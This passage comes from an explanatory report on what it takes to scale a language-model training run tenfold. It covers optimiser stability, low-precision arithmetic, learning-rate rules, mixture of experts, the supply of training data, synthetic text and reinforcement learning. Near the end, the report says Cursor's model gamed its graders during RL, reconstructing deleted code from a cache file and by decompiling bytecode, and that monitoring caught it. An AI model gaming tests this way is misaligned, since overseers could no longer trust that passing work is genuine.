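Kimi K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Its scores rose to the cap of 100 early in the run and fell to a normal range after about 30% of it, with no further adjustment. The model has 32 billion active parameters, so the run took about 3 x 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than PaLM's and about 1/330 as much as the run in the example.

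Later teams found that the method doesn't always work unchanged in other models. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model in which several heads share one set of keys. In early tests, clipping kept shrinking the shared parameters faster than training could restore them, until they were close to zero. The team had to change how it divided the shrinking between queries and keys.

Clipping the scores doesn't prevent every kind of divergence either. *Musec* (2026) finds that in small runs at a very high learning rate, Muon diverges with or without QK-Clip, while a method that limits the strength of the whole update keeps converging. The Qwen team also used Muon and trained its model without clipping scores or seeing a spike, and it credits its new design for this.

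Muon also shows how research and engineering can depend on each other. It needs whole matrices, but large runs split matrices across many chips. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success with Muon partly to luck. The software available then happened to keep most matrices whole, and the model's many small experts kept the extra calculation manageable. Newer versions of that software divide the matrices differently, so a company that copies the optimiser today may have to rebuild the system around it.

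### Fewer bits for each number

Chips work faster when each number takes up fewer bits, but shorter formats cover a smaller range or leave larger gaps between numbers. OPT-175B used a 16-bit format called FP16, which goes up to 65,504 and rounds anything below about 3 x 10^-8 to zero. Because many numbers in the backward calculation are that small, the software multiplies the loss by a large factor beforehand and divides the results by the same factor afterwards. It lowers the factor whenever a number overflows. In OPT's run, the factor fell towards zero around the times when the loss diverged.

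Most developers have since moved to bfloat16, which covers the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps only two or three significant digits. The next step down, FP8, uses 8 bits and doubles the top speed of an H100 to about 2 x 10^15 operations a second. Most FP8 training uses a variant that has only eight values between 1 and 2, and none above 448. If a matrix contains one very large number, scaling the matrix to fit it can make the ordinary numbers so small that they lose digits or become zero.

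DeepSeek's report on its V3 model describes a method for low-precision training that has worked. Each group of 128 intermediate results and each block of 128 by 128 parameters has its own scale factor, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own group or block. The chip also moves its running sums into 32-bit numbers every 128 terms to limit the buildup of rounding errors. The most sensitive parts, such as attention and the output layer, stay in longer formats. On two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run. DeepSeek never had to return V3 to an earlier checkpoint because of a loss spike.

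A planner would still want a more precise test. On a loss of 1.86, 0.25% is nearly 0.005 nats. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by that much at 10^27 FLOP takes almost twice the compute, which would cancel the gain in speed. DeepSeek gave 0.25% as an upper bound, and differences that small can come from chance alone. The real penalty could be close to zero, but the published test is too imprecise to show whether the doubling of speed comes with no penalty or brings no net benefit.

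The length of a training run affects stability, as does the model's size. In 2024 a team at Intel's Habana Labs trained a model with 7 billion parameters in FP8, and it diverged after about 200 billion tokens. Earlier FP8 tests had been too short to reach that point. The team traced the failure to one type of layer that produced increasingly large outliers as training went on, and fixed it by rescaling that layer's output. An FP8 recipe that passes a test on 100 billion tokens could therefore still fail in a run of 100 trillion.

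### Learning rates that no longer fit

A single parameter w shows why the learning rate has a limit. Suppose that its best value is 0 and that the loss is h x w²/2, where h measures how steeply the loss curves. An update at learning rate r changes w to:

(1 - r x h) x w

If r x h is between 0 and 2, each update moves w closer to 0. If it is above 2, each update carries w past 0 to a point farther away than before. In a real model, h differs between directions and changes during training, so a rate that was safe in one model can be too high in another.

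Width, the number of values that a layer passes on for each token, is the clearest cause. A unit in a layer of width n adds up n weighted inputs. At the start the weights are random and largely cancel out, so the sum grows only as √n. The changes made in training don't cancel, because they all push in a direction that lowers the loss. AdamW moves each weight by about r, so together they change the sum by about n x r. To keep that change the same size in a wider model, the learning rate has to fall in proportion:

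new rate = old rate x (old width / new width)

This rule belongs to muP, a scheme that Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI published in 2022. It applies to the matrices inside the network, and other parts have their own rules. Attention scores, for example, are divided by the length of a key instead of its square root. With these changes, the best learning rate for a narrow model stays close to the best one for a wide model, so a team can tune the narrow model and reuse its settings for the wide one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training it.

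The example company needs to make a modest correction to its learning rate. Ten times the compute means a model about 3.2 times larger. If depth and width grow together, each grows about 1.5-fold, and the rule lowers the learning rate to 68% of its old value. Without this correction, updates inside the network would be about 47% too large. That might not make training diverge, but it could easily raise the final loss by more than FP8 does, and nothing would alert the company to the mistake.

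The width rule doesn't account for other changes that come with a tenfold increase in compute. The run has 3.2 times as many tokens, which tends to favour a lower learning rate, and a larger batch, which tends to favour a higher one. The rule also depends on the optimiser. To deal with this, the Qwen team refitted the formulas that predict the best learning rate and batch size for its new design, which called for higher values of both, and confirmed each in separate tests. The team also no longer starts with small batches and enlarges them, because doing so took 18.8% more updates and gave no better result.

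### Model design as the removal of bottlenecks

These fixes do little for small models. Query-key normalisation hardly improves one, and residual connections matter little in a network of five layers. On one view, the main purpose of architecture research is to remove whatever would stop the next increase in size from improving the model, and small reductions in loss at a fixed size are a side effect. A smooth scaling law then holds only while nothing in the design, the data or the arithmetic prevents that improvement.

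A bottleneck in this sense usually starts as a slight inefficiency and grows with the model until extra compute brings almost no improvement. Older recurrent networks, for example, had to compress everything they had read into a fixed-size memory, which was a minor limitation for a sentence but a serious one for a book. Attention lets the model look back at every earlier token, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and this became the next bottleneck.

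Mixture of experts is the clearest case. A dense model that stores ten times as much knowledge needs ten times as much compute for each token, even though most of that knowledge is irrelevant to that token. A mixture of experts avoids this by replacing one large block in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and using a small router to pick a few of them for each token. *Kimi K2* has 384 experts per layer and uses 8 at a time, so it stores about 1 trillion parameters but computes with only 32 billion for each token.

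The Kimi team kept the number of active experts at 8, varied the total, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 1.5. The version with 384 experts needed 1.69 times less compute than the one with 64, and 1.15 times less than the one with 256. So adding experts still helps, but the gain gets smaller, and each added expert makes the model harder to spread over the chips. Over the next year, Moonshot went a bit further in the same direction with *Kimi K3*, which uses 16 of 896 experts. The company says all its changes since K2 together have the same effect as 2.5 times the compute.

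How much a mixture of experts gains over a dense model is less certain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another of a 20-fold gain at only 10^20. These estimates can't both be right about the size of the advantage, but both show it growing with compute, as the bottleneck view predicts.

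An obvious weakness of this view, though, is that anyone can name the bottleneck a method removed once the method has succeeded at a large size. It would be more useful to know in advance which methods become more effective with size, and how many of the field's improvements are of this kind.

### Which methods gain with size

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this directly. They started from an estimate in "Algorithmic progress in language models" (2024) that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They measured the compute-equivalent gain, which is 10 if the old method needs 10 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss.

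They first put older components, one at a time, back into a small modern Transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The improvements also overlapped. All of them together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before 2017, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Even with generous allowances for data and other untested factors, the total stayed under 100.

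To look for the rest, the team trained both designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The two loss curves had different slopes. If reducible loss falls as C^-p with the old method and as C^-q with the new one, setting the two losses equal gives:

gain = constant x C^(1 - p/q)

When q is larger than p, the gain grows as compute increases, even if nobody invents anything new. Forethought reports that in the paper's first version, the Transformer's advantage was about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 28 at 10^17, so it slightly more than doubled with each tenfold increase in compute.

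Extended to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, the revised results break down like this:

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Grows with compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 split between parameters and tokens | 352 | yes |
| Switch to the Chinchilla split | 3.7 | yes |
| Everything else included | 2.6 | treated as constant |
| All together | about 3,360 | |

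On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on size account for 88% of the total. A Transformer with the older components had nearly the same slope as a modern one, so the many small refinements after 2017 seem to help about equally at any size.

The table extrapolates far beyond the experiments. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest Transformer tested would take about 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the point where the table applies. Gundlach and colleagues find that if the difference between the slopes is 25% larger or smaller, the two large changes still account for most of the gain, but the total gain changes a lot. They also acknowledge that LSTMs might do better with as much tuning as Transformers have had. They counted mixture of experts as a constant factor of two, which is probably too low and should grow, given the estimates above. Better training data may also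 account for part of past gains, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues.

The measure also leaves out stability. Gundlach and colleagues note that some components that save little compute, such as a newer form of normalisation, make training much more reliable. A method that prevents a large run from diverging can appear to have almost no value on their scale, because the small run used to test it would have been stable without it.

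Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks the finding matters less for year-to-year progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own software without more chips. That looks less likely if past improvements came mostly from adding compute to a few old inventions. He accepts the direction of the argument, but says the size of the effect depends on how companies measure their progress.

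In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 x 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the methods appear to have improved 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of size, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 x 10^25 to match that model, the improvement at constant compute is 2.5-fold. Most of the apparent progress remains because compute only tripled between the two measurements.

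Both can be right, since they use different baselines. Gundlach and colleagues compare with a method from 2012 across many orders of magnitude, and they also point out that the result depends on the baseline. The efficiency of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against dense Transformers, assuming, as they do, that the gain over dense Transformers is a constant factor. The choice of baseline also affects how to read the common estimates that methods become about three times more efficient each year, several of which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects. Davidson's conclusion depends on his guess that companies compare with their own recent recipes, and he asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question.

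### Where small tests mislead

The example company would naturally use its own recipe at 10^26 FLOP as the baseline. With ten times the compute, even a method as dependent on size as the Transformer would only slightly more than double its advantage. So the company's ranking of methods at 10^26 FLOP is unlikely to be badly wrong at 10^27.

But a team can't afford to try each new idea at 10^26. If it tests at 10^23, there are four tenfold steps to the final run, and an advantage that grew 2.16-fold at each step would grow about 22-fold overall. A method that needs five times as much compute as the old one in the test could then need less than a quarter as much in the final run. A team that looked only at the 10^23 result would reject it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute before their benefits showed.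 A trick that helps small models can also stop helping, or do harm, in large ones.

The practical approach is to test methods at several sizes and compare how quickly each improves with size. A larger test is worthwhile for a method that is behind but catching up, but not for one whose lead is shrinking. This takes more compute than a single comparison, and the rates of improvement are hard to measure when the differences are small.

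The Qwen team's report shows that some mistakes stay hidden regardless of the slope. Removing the signals that give attention each token's position made almost no difference during pretraining, but after later training the model was much more likely to keep writing without stopping. Letting each layer read only two of the four residual branches did almost no harm at first but did damage as training went on. A larger table of word combinations kept lowering the loss after benchmark scores had stopped improving. A company that compared only pretraining losses in short runs would have misjudged all three changes.

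Stability is easier to test at small size, because a high learning rate can cause some of the failures of larger models in a medium-sized one. The Qwen team trained its old and new designs at four times the best learning rate and kept the rate constant instead of lowering it as usual. The old design spiked often, while the new one stayed stable. Comparing two recipes this way takes little compute, but it doesn't show at what size the better one will fail, and it may miss problems that build up slowly, such as the FP8 outliers.

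### Whether each step has needed a new method

If size alone kept breaking the old methods, the largest runs should have needed the most new ones. The public record doesn't look like that:

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Main departure from common practice | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 x 10^24 | few | about 20 spikes, with restarts |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3 x 10^24 | Muon with QK-Clip | no spikes |
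| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 x 10^24 | FP8 arithmetic | no restarts because of spikes |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 x 10^25 | few | few spikes, no intervention |

Meta's run, the largest here, was also among the most conventional. Meta trained a dense Transformer with AdamW in 16-bit arithmetic, using 15 times PaLM's compute, and reported that it never had to intervene to correct a divergence. Better settings and cleaner data were apparently enough to keep training stable through a more than tenfold increase in compute. Moonshot did need QK-Clip for a run about the size of PaLM's, but mainly because it had switched to an optimiser that made attention scores grow faster.

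So a tenfold step has not always needed a new method. Companies introduced the new methods in the table to get more out of each operation, and some of those methods caused new instabilities. Several steps together do need new methods, because no amount of tuning would have taken the plain networks of 2014 or the LSTMs of 2016 to 10^25 FLOP at a sensible cost. How much tuning can achieve at any given size depends on the inventions already in use.

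The evidence for 10^27 is indirect because no developer has published a detailed account of training above 10^26. A company whose recipe has just worked at 10^26 would make its model about 1.5 times wider and deeper and train it on about three times as much text. Known fixes have worked for similar steps before, so this one is probably an engineering problem. But if the scores, the outliers or the loss start to drift and those fixes can't stop it, the company may not find out until the large run is under way.

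Staying with a proven recipe can also be expensive. Meta chose a dense model over a mixture of experts partly to keep training stable. If a mixture of experts needs only half the compute, the low estimate that Gundlach and colleagues used, making the same choice for a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost Meta about $1 billion extra at late-2026 rental prices, which would pay for a lot of testing.

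## Finding ten times the training material

Ten times the compute does not require ten times the text. Since compute is about 6 x parameters x tokens, a company that enlarges its model and its data equally needs √10, or about 3.2, times as many tokens. The example company trained 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens, so it would need about 105 trillion. It could also put all the extra compute into the model, or all of it into data. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives these losses:

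| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished run, 10^26 FLOP | 500 billion | 33 trillion | 0.065 |
| 10^27, larger model only | 5 trillion | 33 trillion | 0.042 |
| 10^27, both enlarged equally | 1.6 trillion | 105 trillion | 0.043 |
| 10^27, more data only | 500 billion | 333 trillion | 0.051 |

In principle, then, the company could use ten times the compute without any new tokens, by training a model with ten times as many active parameters. Its first model was smaller than the compute-optimal size for 10^26 FLOP, so there is room to grow. But the larger model would need about ten times the compute for every token it processes, both for customers and in RL. Much of the demand for data exists because developers want to keep models cheap to run.

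Recent open models are trained on many tokens for their size. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on more than 32 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose largest member has 23 billion active parameters and was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens. Both models used roughly 650 tokens per active parameter, compared with 67 in the example. At 650 tokens per active parameter, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 330 trillion tokens.

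### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the usual reference for the supply, estimates the effective stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock excludes text too poor to use and allows for training on the rest several times. Repetition raised the estimate by a factor of two to five, which implies something like 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens. The balanced run's 105 trillion tokens would use most or all of those, and 330 trillion is more than the estimated effective stock.

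These estimates have changed a lot. In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, because it counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages can beat collections of books and papers, and the estimated supply rose fivefold.

The supply of training text depends as much on the filter as on the size of the web. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses a public dataset of 240 trillion tokens, drawn from everything the web archive Common Crawl had collected before 2023. The dataset's best-known filtered version keeps only 3.8 trillion. A company with no other data would have to train on that version 28 times to reach 105 trillion tokens. With a looser filter called RefinedWeb, which keeps 13% of the text, it would need 3.4 passes.

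### Reading the same text again

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published the standard result on repeating training data in 2023. As *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises it, up to about four passes over the same data work almost as well as fresh text, further passes help until about the sixteenth, and the gains end at around 40. The 2023 paper's formula counts a repeated token as a fraction of a fresh one, and the fraction shrinks with each pass.

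That formula cannot describe a model getting worse with more training. This happens when a model reads the same text so often that it starts to memorise it instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a separate penalty for this overfitting, which grows with the number of extra passes over the text and with the model's size relative to the amount of distinct text.

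The team tested each formula by training the models it recommended. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 x 10^19 FLOP, the older formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the new one recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model had the lower perplexity, 17.7 against 19.3. So when text is scarce, using extra compute for a larger model can help more than using it for further passes over the same text.

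Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the same effect on a grid of models with 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. They also fitted the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average:

2.7 x (tokens per parameter)^0.24

For the example's 67 tokens per parameter, that gives about seven passes. Their second formula gives the loss added by repetition, in bits per byte of text:

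0.0203 x z^1.07, where z = extra passes x parameters / distinct tokens

Suppose the company finds no new text and reads its 33 trillion tokens 3.15 times to reach 105 trillion:

- z = 2.15 x 1.6 / 33 ≈ 0.10
- added loss ≈ 0.0018 bits per byte
- at 4.5 bytes per token, about 0.0055 nats per token

This would cancel a quarter of the 0.022 nats that the balanced run gains. Under the 2023 formula, the penalty is only about 0.0003 nats, because that formula treats repetition as having slightly less data, which hardly matters at this size. In the newer formula, the penalty depends on the ratio of model size to amount of text, so it stays the same as both grow together, while the gain from each tenfold step shrinks.

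Neither formula is backed by data near 10^27 FLOP. An added loss of 0.0018 bits per byte is also smaller than 0.002, the smallest difference Chai and Xiong could reliably measure in their small models. A planner can trust that two or three passes over the data are far better than one, but not that repeated data works as well as new data.

Training methods can reduce the damage. Weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, cut the overfitting penalty by about 70% when Lovelace and colleagues set it to ten times its usual strength. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random tokens from the model during training, which helped as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. The order of the text also matters. Chai and Xiong found that repeating one portion of the data several times before moving to the next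 raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, far more than the penalty in the example.

### Lower standards and other media

A company can also train on worse text instead of repeating its best text. Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme case, with no filtering. They took a random 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of different sizes on the raw text and on each version for as long as it helped. Small models did best on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw text after enough training. Large models could even learn something from documents whose words the team had shuffled, presumably because related words still appeared in the same document.

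However, the compute at which unfiltered text beats filtered text rises steeply with the amount of text. For all 240 trillion tokens, the team estimates it at around 10^30 FLOP, a thousand times the planned run, so the example company should still filter. It should probably filter less than it did at 10^26, and it can keep some weaker text if it labels the quality. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained only on the best tier of data began to get worse beyond about 10^21 FLOP, after too many passes over the same data. Models that also trained on the lower tiers, with each text tagged by quality, kept improving.

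Images, audio and video would add a lot of material, but estimates of how much vary widely. Epoch AI once thought they might triple the data available for training, while its *AI in 2030* allows for a tenfold increase or more. At the usual conversion of 30 tokens per second, 100 trillion tokens is about 930 million hours of video. It is much less clear what a model learns from video that helps it write code or answer questions, and Villalobos and colleagues left other media out of their estimate of the data stock for similar reasons.

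### Text written by models

Companies can also have models write training text. Usually a small model rephrases existing web pages, for instance as questions and answers. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), this covers a wider range of material at a lower cost than having a large model write without source text.

The broadest published test of synthetic training data is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which covered more than 1,000 trained models. At larger data budgets, a mix of one third rephrased text and two thirds natural text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than natural text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than natural text. Mixtures that included textbooks a model wrote from scratch showed signs of "model collapse", in which models get worse by learning from other models' output. Using models larger than about 8 billion parameters to generate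 the training text did not reliably improve it.

Neither volume nor price would prevent a developer from using a model to generate a third of the example's 105 trillion tokens, or 35 trillion. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 2 x (8 x 10^9) x (3.5 x 10^13) = 5.6 x 10^23 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the planned run's compute. *AI in 2030* reports that OpenAI was generating around 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. At that rate, generating 35 trillion would take just under a year.

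Variety is harder to get. The K2-Horizon models trained on about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and for most of them the full corpus was 22 trillion tokens. The team calls diversity the main constraint on its data design. A model generating this much text tends to repeat a few patterns, so the team varied many attributes of each request independently, which gave 66 billion possible combinations for programming tasks alone. It based other texts on documents retrieved from the web. Repetitive text compresses better, so the team then checked the finished data with a compression program and found that it compressed about as well as natural text.

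More surprisingly, the team left most of this text unchecked. It did not compare the mathematical solutions with known answers or run the generated code. It argues that a model learns from each token separately, so a document that contains "2+2=5" teaches one wrong token among many right ones. The largest model in the family scores close to other open models of its size, so this much synthetic text does no obvious harm in a run of about 2 x 10^24 FLOP. The company's planned run would use 500 times as much compute.

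Some small-scale results are stronger. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) gave models of up to 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text they would normally need, and repeatedly rewrote it to bring out what the models had not yet absorbed. The rewriting was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as plain repetition. *It's All Training* (2026) goes further and trains small models only on synthetic text, with 10 to 140 times fewer tokens than comparable models. One of them declined to answer questions on about 67% of the subjects outside its source documents, compared with 7% for a model trained on the web. That is good behaviour, but it also suggests that rewriting a small set of sources does not supply facts missing from them.

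### Better data against better models

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how much data work has contributed so far. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took one public model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and include each year's changes in design, optimiser and settings. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had voted up, to Ultra-FineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which pages improve a model. Patel and Han then trained combinations of recipes and datasets at several compute budgets up to 10^19 FLOP.

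They could not compare losses, because the lowest achievable loss differs between datasets. Instead they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and they repeated runs to reduce noise. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data gave the same gain as using 12.0 times the compute, and six years of improvements in models gave the same gain as using 3.7 times. The two effects hardly depended on each other, and adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold, and data accounts for two thirds of that on a logarithmic scale.

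Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research was unimportant. They think it mainly helped by removing bottlenecks that prevented the use of more compute, which a test at 10^19 FLOP cannot show. They also think clean data may matter less for large models, because small models have less capacity to waste on poor data. The experiment covers only pretraining and did not test whether synthetic text can extend a dataset without harming the model.

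Another reason for caution is that a run of 10^19 FLOP, at 20 tokens per parameter, uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than even the 2019 dataset contains. The experiment therefore mostly measured the quality of the data, while a company planning for 10^27 FLOP also needs enough of it. The experiment does show that choosing text well has helped a lot, at least for small models.

### The late 2020s

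Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80% chance that models would use up the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032. It would run out sooner if companies trained smaller models on more data. If companies split compute between model size and data in the most efficient way, the stock would last until a training run of about 5 x 10^28 FLOP, which the researchers expected in 2028. If models used five times more data than that, it would last until 2027. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team has already said that data had become its limit.

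At the example's ratio of tokens to parameters, a run of 10^28 FLOP needs 333 trillion tokens, and one of 10^29 needs about a quadrillion. At DeepSeek's ratio, the runs need roughly one quadrillion and 3.3 quadrillion tokens, or about 3.5 and 11 times the central estimate of the stock. That estimate already allows for repetition, so the company could not make up the shortfall by training on the same text repeatedly.

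One option is to enlarge the model without adding data. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could be worth up to two more tenfold steps before the gains level off, though the models would be expensive to run. Epoch AI estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens could be available by 2030, counting other media, repeated passes over the same data and the growth of the web. That would be enough for training runs of 6 x 10^28 to 2 x 10^32 FLOP. A shortage of data probably won't stop the next step or two, but the range is too wide to predict when it will come. *AI in 2030* adds that more of the compute may go to reinforcement learning, which needs little human-written text.

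### Bought, built or discovered

Companies can buy some of this material. DeepSeek lists public web pages and data licensed from third parties as its two main sources for pretraining. But companies have spent far less on data than on compute, and there is no second internet's worth of text for sale. Purchases matter more for specialised material, such as hard problems whose answers a program can check.

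Extracting, deduplicating and filtering hundreds of trillions of tokens is engineering, and so is running a known rephrasing method at scale. The company may need nothing more for the step to 10^27 FLOP. Making two or three passes over the data, loosening the filter somewhat and using synthetic text for a third of the tokens would together cover the 105 trillion tokens. Each of these methods has worked in public tests, though only in much smaller runs.

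Choosing the mix is closer to research, because the leading companies keep their recipes secret and each has to find its own. Much of the work is trial and error, in which companies train small models on different data and compare the results. This is cheap by the standards of the field. The 1,000 models in the study of synthetic data took a little over 100,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $300,000 at the H100 prices of October 2026. Testing whether the winning mix is still best for a large model costs much more, and the experiments on filtering and repetition both suggest that the best mix changes with model size. At 10^28 FLOP and beyond, a company that wants small models will also need far more synthetic text than anyone has publicly shown to work.

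## Scaling reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gets around the shortage of text because the model writes its own training material. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) contrasts learning from the model's own output with pretraining, where the model imitates a fixed outside dataset. All the text for pretraining exists before the run begins, but in an RL run the current model has to write every batch, a grader has to score it, and the chips have to train the model on it before it goes out of date.

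A common method is GRPO, which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. One update works like this:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times, say 16.
2. A grader gives each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. The software subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It changes the parameters to make the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.

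If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, each success scores +1.73 and each failure scores -0.58. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. RL therefore needs a model that already solves some of its problems some of the time. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits pretraining on a lot of mathematics and code for giving the base model plausible solutions to choose from.

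More attempts help on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 8 attempts have an 8% chance of including a success, and 512 attempts have a 99% chance. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 hours of H200 chip time to study how to divide an RL compute budget. The best number of attempts per problem grew with the budget and then levelled off. In one set of experiments, increasing the number from 512 to as many as 2,048 brought no further gain.

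They also found that easy and hard problems need different training settings. Two standard constraints, one that keeps the model's output varied and one that keeps the model close to its starting point, helped on easy problems but made training on hard ones unstable. A company that moves to harder tasks may have to change its settings as well as its budget.

### Where the machinery stalls

Large RL systems usually divide their chips into generators, which write the attempts, and trainers, which update the parameters. Generation is slow because the model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory for each token. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so a generator would have to write around 300 attempts at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. Prices seem to reflect how slow generation is. In *Introducing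 Composer 2.5*, the code-editor company Cursor charges five times as much for a token its own coding model writes as for one it reads.

Attempts have also become long, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens at Cursor. At 100 tokens a second, a 300,000-token attempt takes 50 minutes, while a pretraining update in Meta's large test took about 20 seconds. If the trainers wait for the slowest attempt in each batch, most of the cluster sits idle.

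The usual solution is to run generators and trainers at the same time, but the trainers then learn from attempts generated by an older version of the model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) compares two ways of handling this. In the better one, the generators receive new parameters after every update and continue their half-finished attempts, so one attempt can contain the work of several versions. The trainers pause if they get more than eight updates ahead. This method cut idle time and reached about the same final performance as the other with less compute.

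The software corrects for old attempts by comparing how likely each token is under the trainer's model and under the generator's. But generators and trainers run different code and round numbers differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters, and RL is very sensitive to this error. To reduce it, Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer in 32-bit numbers in both the generator and the trainer, which raised the success rate that training was approaching from 52% to 61%.

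A larger run also gives the model many more chances to find a weakness in a grader. Cursor creates some of its tasks by deleting a feature from a working program, asking the model to rebuild it, and grading the result with the program's own tests. In one case the model used a leftover cache file to work out what the deleted code had looked like. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. The tests passed both times, so training would have rewarded the shortcut, but Cursor caught these cases with monitoring tools.

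Long attempts also make a single final score less useful. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of good calls, the mistake hardly affects that score. To correct such mistakes, Cursor inserts a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next step. It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint.

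### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues wanted to make RL as predictable as pretraining. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, and measured its success on 1,000 others. The success rate R followed an S-shaped curve in compute C:

R = R0 + (A - R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R0 is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run correctly predicted the success rate over the next 50,000.

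Under this formula, a tenfold increase in compute has a very different effect in RL than in pretraining. With B at about 2, roughly the value for the paper's best recipe, ten times the compute takes a run from half of its possible gain to 99% of it. The next tenfold increase adds less than one percentage point. This holds for a fixed model and set of problems, so a company that wants further gains has to raise the ceiling.

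| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | much higher ceiling |
| Longer attempts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger batches | higher ceiling, slower start |
| 32-bit numbers in the last layer | higher ceiling |
| Newer formulas for the update (CISPO or GSPO) | higher ceiling |
| Generators and trainers working at the same time | speed |
| Ways of averaging and normalising the scores | speed |

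The division between choices that affect speed and those that affect the ceiling isn't strict. Khatri and colleagues list the choice of problems among the things that mainly affect speed, but in a separate test, dropping problems that the model already solved 90% of the time raised the ceiling. After they combined the best choices into one recipe, undoing any single one barely changed the ceiling. Model size had a much clearer effect. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of its RL compute.

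As in pretraining, short tests can mislead, because small batches looked better early on and then fell behind. Khatri and colleagues recommend comparing fitted ceilings instead of early scores. This is sensible but requires runs long enough to show the ceiling, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that most runs end before that point. On the part of the curve they cover, a straight line in the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-curve. Forecasts from both predicted results well in mathematics up to about twice the compute, but were less reliable in coding and planning.

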